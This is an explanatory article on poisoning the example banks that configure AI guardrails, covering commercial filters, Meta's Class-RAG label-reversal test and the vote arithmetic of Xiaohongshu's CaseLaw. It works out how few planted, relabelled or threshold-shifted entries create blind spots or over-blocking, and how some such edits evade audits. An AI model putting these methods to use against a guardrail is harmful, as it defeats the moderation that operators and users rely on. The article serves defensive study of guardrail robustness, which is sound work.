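# Poisoning and manipulation of the example banks that configure AI guardrails

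## How guardrails use stored examples and who can alter them

A guardrail is a filter outside an AI model that allows or blocks what goes into the model or what comes out of it. A chatbot's guardrail might block a request for help with a burglary before it reaches the chatbot, or hold back an answer that contains a stranger's home address. Because the guardrail is separate from the model, an operator can add, tune or remove it without retraining the model. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), treats a guardrail as a function that returns "allow" or "block" for a given text. A stock refusal replaces whatever the guardrail blocks.

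Such a filter makes two kinds of mistake. It can over-block, which means blocking legitimate content, and it can have blind spots, which are kinds of harmful content it lets through. The false positive rate measures over-blocking as the share of harmless items the filter blocks. The false negative rate measures blind spots as the share of harmful items it allows. Tightening the filter usually lowers the false negative rate and raises the false positive rate.

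Many operators configure a guardrail by giving it examples, either alongside or instead of written rules. The examples are stored in an example bank, where each entry has a label such as "block" or "allow" and sometimes an explanation or its own threshold. Anyone who can change the bank can therefore influence the guardrail. Poisoning is the deliberate adding, altering or relabelling of entries to make the guardrail decide wrongly, and the poisoning rate is the share of the bank that the attacker controls. A bank can also cause wrong decisions without an attacker, for example if most of its harmful examples come from one community's speech. This kind of bias is called skew, whether or not anyone intended it.

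Operators accept the exposure mostly because example banks are quick to update. Collecting and labelling fresh data, retraining a large classifier and testing the result can take days or weeks, while a new entry in a bank can take effect in minutes or hours. Microsoft offers both methods in Azure AI Content Safety, its moderation service for developers. In May 2024 Microsoft said that its "rapid" custom filters, which work from a few examples, took about an hour to deploy for text and a few minutes for images. It said that its "standard" filters, which train a new classifier, would be ready within 24 hours, and Microsoft's *Quickstart* for that version now gives a training time of roughly five to ten hours. The gap is therefore narrower for a classifier with a single category than for a large general one. Fast deployment also leaves reviewers as little as an hour or less to catch a bad entry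 before it takes effect.

### Four ways to use a bank

The simplest way for a guardrail to use stored examples is exact matching. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, the filtering service that Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells to companies building on AI models, does this with word filters. The words come from a profanity list that AWS supplies and from the customer's own additions, according to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*. For files, a guardrail compares hashes, which are short codes computed from the files. With an ordinary hash, changing one pixel of a picture gives an entirely different code. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone slightly alters a picture, so the guardrail counts two codes as a match if they differ in only a few places. A wrong entry does damage only where it matches, so a wrong perceptual hash affects one picture and its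 near-copies, while a short common word can match thousands of harmless messages.

The second method, comparison by embedding, is meant to catch the paraphrases that exact matching misses. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text or image, computed so that similar items lie close together. The guardrail computes the embedding of each new message and finds the stored entries with the closest embeddings, a step called retrieval. It then blocks the message if any "block" entry is close enough, or else takes a vote among the nearest few. Kong's *AI Semantic Prompt Guard Policy* describes one such product, a gateway (software that sits between an application and the models it calls) that compares incoming prompts with stored allow and deny lists.

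Azure's rapid filters also use stored examples. Microsoft says they match text using embedding search with a lightweight classifier, whereas its blocklists match only exact text. According to Microsoft's *Use the custom categories (rapid) API (preview)*, a customer creates an "incident", adds a few sample texts and deploys the incident, and the service then starts to detect similar content. The customer can later list the samples and delete any of them.

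In the third method, the guardrail retrieves the nearest entries and passes them to a language model, which uses them as worked examples and makes the decision itself. Meta's Class-RAG works this way. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means supplying a language model with retrieved material.) In *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) use the same method to moderate advertisements rather than chatbot traffic. They also add reasoning information to the prompt and report enforcing new violation patterns in "O(1) days", meaning a small, roughly constant number of days.

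Outsiders can't easily tell how much of Google's ad moderation runs on retrieval today. Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads in 2025, according to its annual safety report. In *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*, from April 2026, Google credits tools built on its Gemini models with stopping over 99% of policy-violating ads before anyone saw them, but does not mention retrieval. The evidence for an example bank at Google is therefore the 2025 paper.

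NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit, combines the second and third methods. A developer writes sample messages for each thing a user might want, such as asking about a refund, and the toolkit assigns every incoming message to one of these standard, or "canonical", forms. Rules called "dialog rails" in NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails* then determine what the chatbot does next. Normally a language model picks the form. A setting described in NVIDIA's developer reference *nemo_microservices.types.shared_params.user_messages_config* makes the toolkit use embeddings alone, with a similarity threshold and an optional fallback for messages that match nothing well. Red Hat includes the toolkit in its OpenShift AI platform, according to the company's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*.

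NeMo's sample messages have a narrower role than the name NeMo Guardrails suggests. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) point out that the canonical forms serve NeMo's topical guardrails, which keep a conversation on its planned path, and not its safety guardrails. For harmful content, an NVIDIA tutorial adds Llama Guard, a Meta classifier that works from written categories. A bad sample message in NeMo would therefore most likely make a chatbot refuse a permitted subject or discuss a forbidden one.

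Besides word filters, Amazon Bedrock lets a customer define "denied topics". According to AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, a guardrail can have up to 30 topics, each with a definition of up to 200 characters and, optionally, up to five sample phrases of up to 100 characters each. Bedrock is harder to classify because the page doesn't explain how the phrases enter the decision. They could work as retrieved examples, as part of a fixed prompt or in some other way. One bad phrase would make up at least a fifth of a topic's examples, though the written definition may limit its effect.

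The fourth method uses the entries as training data. Azure's standard filters need at least 50 positive samples (examples of what to catch) and accept up to 5,000, with a limit of 10,000 samples in total, including negative ones. Microsoft says a language model then generates more samples from these before training starts. One wrong sample among 50 is a poisoning rate of 2%, and the language model can copy the mistake into many variants. Rapid Response, a pipeline that retrains a guardrail on recently reported attacks, also uses a language model to expand its set of examples. After training, the guardrail no longer uses the bank, so deleting a bad entry has no effect until the operator trains it again. Azure keeps numbered versions, however, so a customer can return to an earlier one. The standard filters handle only English, and Microsoft still labels them a preview. Microsoft continues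 to sell custom categories in 2026 under a newer brand, *Foundry Safety*.

### One message, before and after a bad entry

API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails*, the documentation for the AISIX gateway, describes an embedding method that gives each pair of texts a similarity score between −1 and 1. The gateway blocks a message that scores at or above a set threshold against any "deny" example.

Suppose a credit union wants its chatbot to avoid investment advice. A customer asks, "How much interest does my savings account pay?" For simplicity, assume each embedding has two numbers, the first roughly representing investing and the second everyday account business. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which have a clear meaning. The embedding of the customer's message is (0.28, 0.96).

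A common similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. To compute it, the guardrail multiplies the embeddings' first numbers, multiplies their second numbers, adds the two products, and divides by the product of their lengths. All the embeddings here have a length of about 1, so the division barely changes the result. For an entry at (0.96, 0.28), the score is 0.28 × 0.96 + 0.96 × 0.28, or about 0.54. The first two entries in the table are sample phrases that AWS suggests for an investment topic. The other entries and all the numbers are invented.

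| Entry | Label | Embedding | Similarity to the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is investing in the stocks better than bonds? | block | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.54 |
| Should I invest in gold? | block | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.28 |
| How do I open a savings account? | allow | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.96 |
| When does my fixed-term deposit mature? | allow | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.94 |
| *Added later:* What rate do your savings accounts offer? | block (wrong) | (0.38, 0.92) | 0.99 |

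With a blocking threshold of 0.80 and only the first four entries, the customer gets an answer because the closest "block" entry scores 0.54. Then someone adds the fifth entry, an innocent question mislabeled "block". It scores 0.99, so the guardrail blocks the message, even though the model and the customer's wording haven't changed. The guardrail still handles questions about stocks and gold as before, so a test on investment questions would not reveal the problem.

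A majority vote among the three nearest entries is somewhat harder to manipulate. In the original bank, the vote is two to one for allowing. Adding the bad entry pushes the stocks question out of the top three but leaves the count unchanged, so the attacker needs a second bad entry. Relabelling takes only one edit. Changing the label of "How do I open a savings account?" from allow to block in the original bank removes a correct vote and adds a wrong one, which makes the vote two to one against the customer.

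The threshold needs as much protection as the entries. If someone lowers it from 0.80 to 0.50, the stocks question, which scores 0.54, is enough by itself to block the savings question, even in a bank with no poisoned entries. API7 ships no default threshold because a score is meaningful only for the embedding model that produced it. Replacing that model changes the vector for every entry at once, and NVIDIA's *Custom Embedding Providers for NeMo Guardrails* shows developers how to replace it in NeMo.

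The edits an attacker needs to create a blind spot depend on how the guardrail uses its examples. In AISIX, a match with a deny example overrides any match with an allow example, so an attacker can't get a forbidden message through by adding a similar allow example. The attacker has to remove or rewrite the deny example, or raise the threshold for a match. If the guardrail instead takes a vote among the retrieved examples or has a language model weigh them, adding an allow example can be enough.

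AISIX also shows a blocked caller which guardrail acted but never which example matched, so that people can't map the policy by trial and error. This is a sensible defense against attackers, but it also means the credit union's customer can't find out that an ordinary question about savings is on the deny list. The operator, who can look up the scores, has to find the bad entry.

### Who writes the entries

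Few banks have a single author. Four kinds of contributor recur, and each could push the guardrail in either direction.

| Writer | Route into the bank | How over-blocking could arise | How a blind spot could arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Reports, appeals, ratings and other feedback | Rivals or organised groups report lawful posts as harmful | Spammers appeal until their material counts as harmless |
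| Reviewers | Labels and written explanations | A reviewer marks the ordinary speech of a disliked group as harmful | A bribed reviewer clears a particular seller's scams |
| Vendors and list maintainers | Ready-made lists and their updates | A maintainer under government pressure adds lawful criticism | A maintainer drops entries that would affect a favoured party |
| Generator models (language models that write or multiply examples) | Synthetic examples and paraphrases | Paraphrases of harmful entries drift onto harmless subjects | The model writes few examples in some languages or styles |

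The last row is mostly about skew. A generator model can produce a lopsided set of examples without anyone intending it, though a person who controls the model's instructions may well have a motive to skew the set.

Google's ad business shows several of these routes, though the company does not say which of them feed a bank. Google acted on over four times as many user reports in 2025 as in 2024, an increase it attributes to Gemini. Acting on a report may only mean removing one ad, but a confirmed report is also an obvious candidate for a new example. Google's *How automation is used in content moderation* describes enforcement AI modelled on human reviewers' decisions, so the AI can retain a reviewer's habits after the cases he handled are closed. In the image-ad system of *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (2024), a person or a model may supply the first label for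 an image known to break the rules, and that label spreads automatically to images with nearby embeddings, so a mistake in the first label is repeated across them.

An attacker with stolen credentials can also change the examples directly, without having to fool a reviewer. Adding or deleting samples in Azure's rapid filters requires an API key, a password-like code that a program sends with each request. Azure's standard filters read their samples from a file in the customer's cloud storage, so anyone who can edit that file before training can change what the classifier learns. AWS requires an account with the right permissions, and API7's enterprise version requires an administrator's token.

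### Availability and integrity

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks of this kind partly by the attacker's goal. An availability attack disrupts other people's timely and reliable use of a system. An integrity attack makes the system fail at its purpose and give the answers the attacker wants. In poisoning, the two differ mainly in breadth. Availability poisoning degrades a model's decisions overall, while targeted poisoning, a type of integrity attack, changes its decisions on a few chosen items.

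Whether a guardrail over-blocks or has a blind spot does not reliably show which kind of attack it suffered. Over-blocking sometimes does result from an availability attack, and the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists an early attack that raised spam filters' false positives under that heading. But the same heading includes a case in which detectors in industrial plants learned from poisoned sensor data and then missed real attacks, which is a blind spot. And an attack that makes a guardrail block every mention of one trade union, while it still treats all other messages correctly, is an integrity attack, although all of the new errors are false positives.

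Availability poisoning is broad enough that it usually shows up in ordinary performance figures, but targeted poisoning may not. If a guardrail handles a million harmless messages a day and an attacker makes it block the 500 that mention the union, the false positive rate rises by 0.05 percentage points, which would look like noise on most dashboards. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cite an impossibility result on defending against attacks on a whole subpopulation of the data. They recommend measures that include access controls, data cleaning and provenance records, which for an example bank would show who supplied each entry, when, and who checked it.

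The taxonomy defines poisoning as an attack on the training stage, so the definition must be broadened somewhat to cover example banks. A guardrail that looks up stored examples when it makes a decision can use a new entry without any training. Defences that change the training algorithm therefore do not apply, but access controls, data cleaning and provenance still do.

The taxonomy also distinguishes attackers who control the labels from those who don't. This distinction applies well to example banks and separates the writers in the table above. An attacker who controls the labels can flip them. Ruining a classifier's general performance this way may take a large share of the data, but changing its answer on a chosen target may take only several samples. In "clean-label" attacks, the attacker supplies the examples but someone else labels them. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of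 people who submit files to a threat-intelligence platform, where antivirus signatures or another outside method assigns the label. A user who files reports is usually in this weaker position, provided that somebody checks the reports. A reviewer controls the labels from the start, and a list maintainer normally controls both the entry and its label.

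## What Meta's Class-RAG does when its library labels are reversed

A gateway that blocks on similarity alone acts on any wrong entry close enough to a message. Class-RAG puts a language model between the entries and the decision, and that model could in principle ignore a plainly wrong entry. To test how closely the model follows the entries, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Class-RAG*, reversed every label in the example bank and counted the verdicts that changed. Nearly all the harmless prompts became "unsafe", but only about one in eight of the harmful ones became "safe".

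### From prompt to verdict

Meta's researchers call the example bank a retrieval library. It holds 3,484 safe entries and 3,566 unsafe ones, each with a text, a label, an embedding and a short explanation of the label. When a prompt arrives, the system computes its embedding and fetches the two nearest safe entries and the two nearest unsafe ones. It places these four entries above the user's text and passes everything to a Llama 3 model that the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, for this task. The model has 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It outputs a single token, and the guardrail uses the probability of the token "unsafe" as its score.

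The model always receives two entries labelled safe and two labelled unsafe, so an attacker can't make the unsafe entries outnumber the safe ones by adding more to the library. Planted "unsafe" entries can only displace other "unsafe" entries. Relabelling an existing entry does more damage than planting a new one, as it does in a vote, because it also removes a correct entry.

The entries come from CoPro, a public dataset of unsafe prompts and harmless rewrites of them, sorted by concept. For each concept, the researchers used k-means clustering to divide the safe prompts into seven groups of similar prompts, did the same for the unsafe prompts, and kept the example at the centre of each group. This reduced 61,128 training prompts to 7,050 entries. Each entry represents eight or nine prompts on average, so one wrong label can affect many similar messages.

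A larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, wrote the explanations. Its prompt included the text, category and label, and asked for a justification of up to 50 words. The prompt did not ask whether the label was right, so a mislabelled entry could get a fluent justification. One sample entry in the paper, which describes a surgeon's steady hand performing an operation, is labelled "unsafe" on the grounds that surgery may trigger or glorify self-harm. An almost identical sentence about a surgeon is labelled "safe". Another "unsafe" entry describes an old man telling stories of his youth and has an error message, "fail to query metagen", instead of an explanation. These problems look unintentional, and a reviewer would probably have caught all of them.

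The larger model also wrote the reasoning in the fine-tuning data, which trained the smaller model to output a verdict, the retrieved examples that supported it, and then an explanation of the connection. In operation, the smaller model stops after the verdict to save time. An operator can log which four entries the system retrieved, but the output no longer shows which of them the model relied on.

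### How much the entries matter

Chen and colleagues report most of their results as the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of blocked items that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful items that the guardrail blocks, or one minus the false negative rate. Lowering the blocking threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. The area under it is 1 for a perfect guardrail and roughly the share of harmful items in the test set for random guessing.

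On CoPro's own test prompts, Class-RAG scored 1.000, but so did a Llama model fine-tuned without any library. The library entries made a much bigger difference on I2P++, an outside dataset that mixes unsafe image prompts with captions of photographs. Class-RAG scored 0.229 there with only the CoPro entries, and 0.791 after the researchers added 1,691 entries from I2P++ and a second outside dataset, with no retraining.

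That increase shows the effect of a library that closely matches the test prompts, since the new entries came from a separate portion of the same datasets. It may also overstate how well the model learned to recognise harm, because all the safe items in I2P++ are photo captions and the model could have learned partly to tell captions from prompts.

Adding just 212 entries, about 3% of the enlarged library, raised the score from 0.229 to 0.548. With the full library, retrieving one safe and one unsafe entry per prompt worked as well as retrieving two of each (0.795 against 0.791).

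Class-RAG scored worse with poorly matched entries than with none. On I2P++, it scored 0.229 with the CoPro entries and 0.377 with no retrieved entries. On the second outside dataset, it scored 0.917 with the CoPro entries and 0.959 with none. Guardrails that were never trained to read retrieved material can have a similar weakness. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?* (2025), inserting harmless documents changed the verdicts of five guardrail models in about 11% of checks on users' inputs and 8% of checks on model outputs.

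### The reversal test

Chen and colleagues swapped the "safe" and "unsafe" labels on the same 7,050 texts and deleted the explanations, which would have contradicted the new labels. They then ran the CoPro test prompts again.

| True label | Prompts | "Unsafe" verdicts, original library | "Unsafe" verdicts, reversed library | Error rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 8,184 | 3 | 8,145 | 0.04% → 99.5% |
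| Unsafe | 9,076 | 9,076 | 7,961 | 0% → 12.3% |

Of the 8,184 safe prompts, 8,142 (99.49%) switched from "safe" to "unsafe", 39 kept the correct verdict, and three had been "unsafe" from the start. Of the 9,076 unsafe prompts, 1,115 (12.29%) became "safe". These counts add up to 17,260, but the paper gives the size of the CoPro test set as 16,344. This unexplained discrepancy is far too small to account for the difference between the two rates.

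Under the reversed library, the model called 93% of all prompts unsafe, but a harmful prompt was about 26 times as likely as a harmless one to be called safe. The model therefore did follow the reversed labels, though with a strong lean towards "unsafe". That lean may arise because the contradictory entries confused the model and it answers "unsafe" when in doubt. Two further runs, one with random labels and one with correct labels but no explanations, would help to separate these effects, but Chen and colleagues report neither.

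Meta's researchers were testing whether the model follows its library, which they consider essential for a guardrail that operators update by editing entries. They see the 99.49% as a success and the 12.29% as a shortcoming, and they plan to make the model follow safe examples more closely. The shortcoming is useful to a defender because it kept almost 88% of the harmful prompts blocked when every label in the library was reversed. Fixing it could make blind spots easier to create.

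### Why harmful prompts were harder to switch

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety fine-tuning, which they say was designed to prevent harmful responses and left the model with memorised unsafe content. This is plausible but unproven. Llama 3 comes in base and instruction-tuned versions, and the researchers don't say which one they started from. The base version would not have had the safety fine-tuning.

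Training on CoPro must also have taught Class-RAG a good deal about these harms. But that training included safe prompts too, so it doesn't by itself explain why only the safe verdicts collapsed. Another possible reason is that harmful prompts often contain words that signal harm regardless of how the neighbouring examples are labelled. Harmless prompts seldom contain equally strong evidence that they are safe, so their verdicts depend more on the retrieved labels.

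A later experiment makes Llama's safety training look less likely as a general explanation. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), language models judged texts for hate speech and then received false feedback from a supposed reviewer. Most of the models were easier to push into calling harmless text hateful than into clearing hateful text, the same lean as Class-RAG's. Llama-3.1-8B leaned the other way, although the experiment used its instruction-tuned version. The comparison is loose because the models received this feedback after a first verdict, whereas Class-RAG reads its entries before it judges. Still, it would be risky to assume that any guardrail built on Llama will err on the side of blocking.

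In the same experiment, feedback with a misleading reason generally changed more verdicts than contradiction without a reason. Chen and colleagues removed the explanations from their reversed library, so they didn't test wrong labels with well-written justifications, the more persuasive kind of bad entry. Class-RAG's procedure for writing explanations would produce such a justification for any mislabelled text.

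The 12.29% may also be too low for new kinds of harm. The test prompts came from the same dataset as the fine-tuning data, and the model could classify them almost perfectly. On I2P++, the Llama model without a library scored only 0.165. Operators add entries mainly for content that the model doesn't yet recognise, so it has little knowledge of its own to counteract a false "safe" label on that content.

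This also limits one possible defence, which is to run the classifier again without retrieved entries and have someone review the messages where the two verdicts differ. A disagreement would be a good sign of a bad entry on familiar content like CoPro's, but legitimate entries would cause many of the disagreements on unfamiliar content.

### Smaller poisoning rates

Few attackers could reverse every label in a library, and an operator would soon notice a guardrail that blocked 99.5% of harmless prompts. The test gives no figure for lower poisoning rates, and its results can't simply be scaled down to estimate one, because reversing every label makes all four retrieved entries misleading at once.

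Suppose the seven entries nearest to a harmless prompt are all harmless, and someone flips 5% of the library's labels at random. The chance that at least one of the seven is now labelled "unsafe" is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Class-RAG would retrieve that entry, because it always fetches the two nearest "unsafe" entries and no genuinely unsafe entry is closer. But the two nearest "safe" entries would almost certainly still be labelled correctly. The model would then have close neighbours with both labels, which the reversal test didn't cover.

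An attacker could come much closer to the test's conditions by reversing the labels for a single concept. The library has at most seven safe and seven unsafe entries per concept, so this would take at most 14 edits, or 0.2% of the library. If prompts about that concept retrieve their four neighbours from those entries, all four will have the wrong label, while verdicts on other subjects will change little. An operator would need both harmless and harmful test prompts for each concept to detect such an attack.

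Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the reversal test on Class-RAG, or a version with only some of the labels flipped. The closest experiment predates Class-RAG and used general language models. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped an increasing share of the example labels in prompts for several tasks, including hate speech detection. Small models' accuracy fell only slightly even when every label was wrong. A large OpenAI model's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was mostly following the false labels. Instruction-tuned models followed the false labels less than models without instruction tuning.

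By that pattern, an 8-billion-parameter model should be fairly hard to mislead. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) found this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose accuracy on hate speech was 66.8% with correct examples and 53.7% with eight examples whose labels were flipped. Class-RAG's accuracy fell from almost 100% to 46%. The test sets differ, but a likely reason for the larger drop is that Class-RAG was trained to base its verdicts on retrieved examples. If so, this training makes a guardrail easier to poison as well as quick to update.

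The closest evidence on a guardrail with a poisoned bank is in *Membrane*. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the memory of a different system, and the share of successful attacks changed by less than one percentage point.

### What came after Class-RAG

In research published in 2026, Class-RAG is mainly a baseline for newer systems. *CARO* (Wu, Lu and Mou, 2026) tested it on Chinese moderation data, where its average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 75.5, compared with 84.2 for ordinary fine-tuning and 89.2 for the CARO system. CARO uses retrieved examples only during training, when it learns to produce its own comparisons. An attacker therefore has no live library to edit, but any poisoned training examples would keep their influence until the next retraining.

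Like Class-RAG, Xiaohongshu's CaseLaw uses a library of examples, but it makes the final judgement by vote instead of with a language model. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests by CaseLaw's developers, a policy change that moved exempted posts to lower risk levels cut Class-RAG's average precision from 79.5% to 66.0%.

Other developers have moved from examples to written rules. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests guardrails that an organisation adapts by editing a policy, which is easier to review than thousands of entries. But these guardrails may also keep flagging content after the policy is changed to allow it. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took harmful items and deleted only the rules each one broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and its reasoning version did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B,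 which was built to enforce written policies, changed its verdict in only 36%.

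## How many planted cases change a vote in Xiaohongshu's CaseLaw

Class-RAG's language model still blocked almost 88% of harmful prompts when every label in its library was wrong. CaseLaw, from the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu, has no such model and decides by a vote among its stored cases, so an attacker who controls enough of them can choose the label. Nine planted cases in a library of 40,000 can overturn a unanimous vote, and in some situations one is enough.

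### From post to vote

In *Case as Judge*, Lu and colleagues describe a system that first summarises each post with a model called NoteCap, which takes in the text, images, sampled video frames and transcribed speech. NoteCap keeps six to eight suspicious fragments word for word and adds a core claim of 150 to 200 words, a topic, a subtopic and the type of expression, such as a complaint. The researchers trained NoteCap on 100,000 annotated posts and then froze it, so policy changes don't alter the summaries. A second frozen model turns each summary into an embedding.

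The system then fetches the 16 nearest cases. Each case has a label (safe, low-risk, mid-risk or high-risk), a written rationale and its own similarity threshold. A case votes for its label only if its similarity to the post reaches that threshold. Cases with subtle signs of risk get higher thresholds, so they vote only on close matches. The label with the most votes wins. A tie goes to the label whose voting cases have the higher mean similarity to the post. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a human moderator.

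The rationales don't affect the vote, so a persuasive explanation for a wrong label could at most mislead a moderator who later checks the case. In Class-RAG, such an explanation might change the classifier's decision.

NoteCap is also very consistent. When Lu and colleagues used it to summarise 5,000 posts five times each, the five nearest cases never changed. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol wrote the summaries instead, the nearest cases changed for 11.6% of safe posts and 7.6% of the others. Consistency makes a wrong decision easier to trace, but it also means that planted cases which affect a post once will affect it every time.

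### Accuracy before and after a policy change

The main test used 50,000 Xiaohongshu posts from a category the platform calls "male-female opposition", meaning antagonism between the sexes. Twenty moderators labelled them. The researchers then simulated a policy change by adding four exemptions, including one for factual accounts of a single person that don't generalise about a sex. This changed the correct label of 10,000 posts. CaseLaw adapted through edits to its library, with no retraining.

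| | CaseLaw, before | CaseLaw, after | Class-RAG, before | Class-RAG, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, average of the four labels | 84.6% | 82.9% | 79.5% | 66.0% |
| Recall, average of the four labels | 83.9% | 82.8% | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| Recall on safe posts | 88.3% | 88.0% | 85.3% | 69.3% |
| Recall on high-risk posts | 90.1% | 83.8% | 78.3% | 65.8% |

CaseLaw's averages barely changed, but its recall on high-risk posts fell by more than six percentage points. About 12% of safe posts weren't labeled "safe" under either policy. Most of these were presumably over-blocked, although the figure also includes any posts sent to human review.

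Part of Class-RAG's drop may come from the lean towards "unsafe" seen in the reversal test, because the exemptions moved posts to lower risk levels. Lu and colleagues call Class-RAG's library "editable" but don't say they relabelled it for the new policy. If they didn't, some of the gap comes from out-of-date labels and is weak evidence about the two designs.

### The voting arithmetic

Lu and colleagues ran no poisoning test and did not estimate how many cases an attacker would need. All the counts in the next table come from a hand calculation based on the voting rule, not from the paper.

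Suppose all 16 cases vote, with *a* votes for the leading label and *b* for the label the attacker wants. A planted case that closely resembles the post enters the nearest 16 and pushes out the most distant one. If each displaced case had voted for the leading label, that label loses a vote and the attacker's label gains one. After *p* such replacements the count is *a* − *p* to *b* + *p*, so the result reverses once *p* exceeds (*a* − *b*)/2.

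| Votes before the attack | Planted cases needed | Existing cases to relabel instead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 16 to 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 to 0, with 13 cases below their thresholds | 4 | 2 |
| No case reaches its threshold | 1 | Relabelling has no effect |
| 8 mid-risk and 8 high-risk, attacker wants "safe" | 6 | 6 |

Four planted cases in the first row, or eight in the second, would produce an 8–8 tie. The attacker has a good chance of winning the tie, because cases written to resemble the target posts will probably have a higher mean similarity than genuine ones. But the figure of five assumes that the planted cases displace majority votes. If the four minority cases are the most distant, the planted cases displace them first, and the attacker needs nine. Nine planted cases that meet their thresholds always win, since they are more than half of 16.

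When only three cases qualify, the planted ones will usually displace cases that had no vote. The majority therefore keeps its three votes, and the attacker needs four to outvote it. When no case qualifies, a single planted case decides a post that a human would otherwise have judged. This is most likely on new subjects, for which the library has few close precedents.

The last row shows a weakness in how CaseLaw handles harmful posts. It counts votes for each risk level separately, so the genuine cases can all agree that a post breaks the rules but split over how serious it is. If they split into five mid-risk and five high-risk votes, six planted "safe" cases can win. Blocking a post that every genuine case votes safe takes nine planted cases. It can therefore be easier to make CaseLaw miss harmful posts than block safe ones, whereas Class-RAG erred towards "unsafe".

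Nine cases are 0.02% of the library. If an attacker instead mislabeled 400 cases at random, or 1%, the 16 cases nearest to a post would include 0.16 wrong ones on average, and the chance of nine or more would be below one in a trillion. The danger therefore depends far more on the share of bad cases around a particular subject than on the overall poisoning rate. The damage is also local, because planted cases can affect only the posts for which they are among the nearest 16.

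The thresholds offer some protection. Before a case enters the library, the operator tries different thresholds on a validation set and weighs the violations caught against the safe posts wrongly flagged. A harmless text labelled "high-risk" should cause false alarms and end up with a high threshold. But the validation set has only 5,000 posts, and if few of them concern the attacker's subject, the text will cause few false alarms.

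Someone who can edit the library directly could also change the thresholds instead of the labels. In a 12–4 vote, raising the thresholds of nine majority cases until they no longer qualify turns the count into 3–4. This takes more edits than relabelling, but an audit of the labels would not detect it because every label stays correct.

### What mathematicians can guarantee

CaseLaw's vote is a variant of an old method called *k*-nearest neighbours, in which the *k* stored examples closest to a new item vote on its label. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, proved how much poisoning such a vote can withstand. If the leading label has *s*ₐ votes and the runner-up has *s*_b, the result can't change as long as the number of poisoned examples is at most

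⌈(*s*ₐ − *s*_b)/2⌉ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The limit is three for a 12–4 vote and seven for a 16–0 vote, in each case one short of a tie. It holds whether the attacker adds, deletes or alters examples, and however cleverly. The method can withstand one more if a fixed ranking of labels breaks ties in the leader's favour, but CaseLaw uses similarity, which an attacker can influence.

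The reasoning extends to CaseLaw's thresholds, because changing one case still takes at most one vote from the leader and gives at most one to a rival. But the reasoning assumes an exact search for the nearest cases, and CaseLaw uses a faster approximate search, so the guarantee isn't strict.

Consulting more neighbours strengthens the guarantee but can reduce accuracy. Jia and colleagues used 5,000 neighbours on two image datasets with 50,000 and 60,000 training examples. A unanimous vote of that size can withstand 2,499 poisoned examples. In their tests, accuracy without an attack was higher with fewer neighbours. In CaseLaw, 5,000 neighbours would be an eighth of the library, and most would have little to do with the post.

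A smaller increase seems to have almost no downside. When Lu and colleagues raised the number of retrieved cases from 16 to 24, precision and recall changed by at most two percentage points, mostly upwards. They didn't test more than 24. With 24 retrieved cases, overturning a unanimous vote would take 13 planted cases instead of nine.

*Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) examined how many real decisions have a wide enough margin by testing whether removing a limited number of suspect examples could change each prediction. On a set of handwritten digits, with up to 0.3% of the examples under suspicion, it proved 75% of predictions safe and found a removal that changed the result for 23%. On a set of small colour photographs, at the same rate, only 36% were safe and 64% could change. A poisoning rate that is tolerable for one bank may therefore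 be far too high for another.

Li and colleagues also found a gap in the earlier proof, which assumes a fixed number of neighbours. Operators often choose that number by testing several values on the training data. Poisoned examples far from an item can change which number is chosen, and so change the item's label. CaseLaw fixes the number at 16, but its thresholds depend on the validation posts, so anyone who corrupted those posts could also change labels indirectly.

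Later work avoids some of the loss of accuracy by replacing the vote. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) measures the distance from a new item to every example of each label. For each label, it discards an equal number of the largest and smallest distances and averages the rest. It then chooses the label with the smallest average. A few planted examples very close to the item have little effect, because the method discards their distances. The guarantee can hold only while attackers control fewer than half of a label's examples, and it assumes that nobody has tampered with the embedding model. Without an attack, FCert was about as accurate as standard methods on both images and text.

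FCert would be hard to apply to CaseLaw as it stands. Wang and colleagues tested it with 5 to 15 images per label, where the images under each label resemble each other. Xiaohongshu's "high-risk" label covers thousands of very different posts, and a new post may resemble only a handful of them. Because FCert averages only the middle distances, it would discard that handful. An operator would probably have to divide the library by subject first, then compare labels within each subject.

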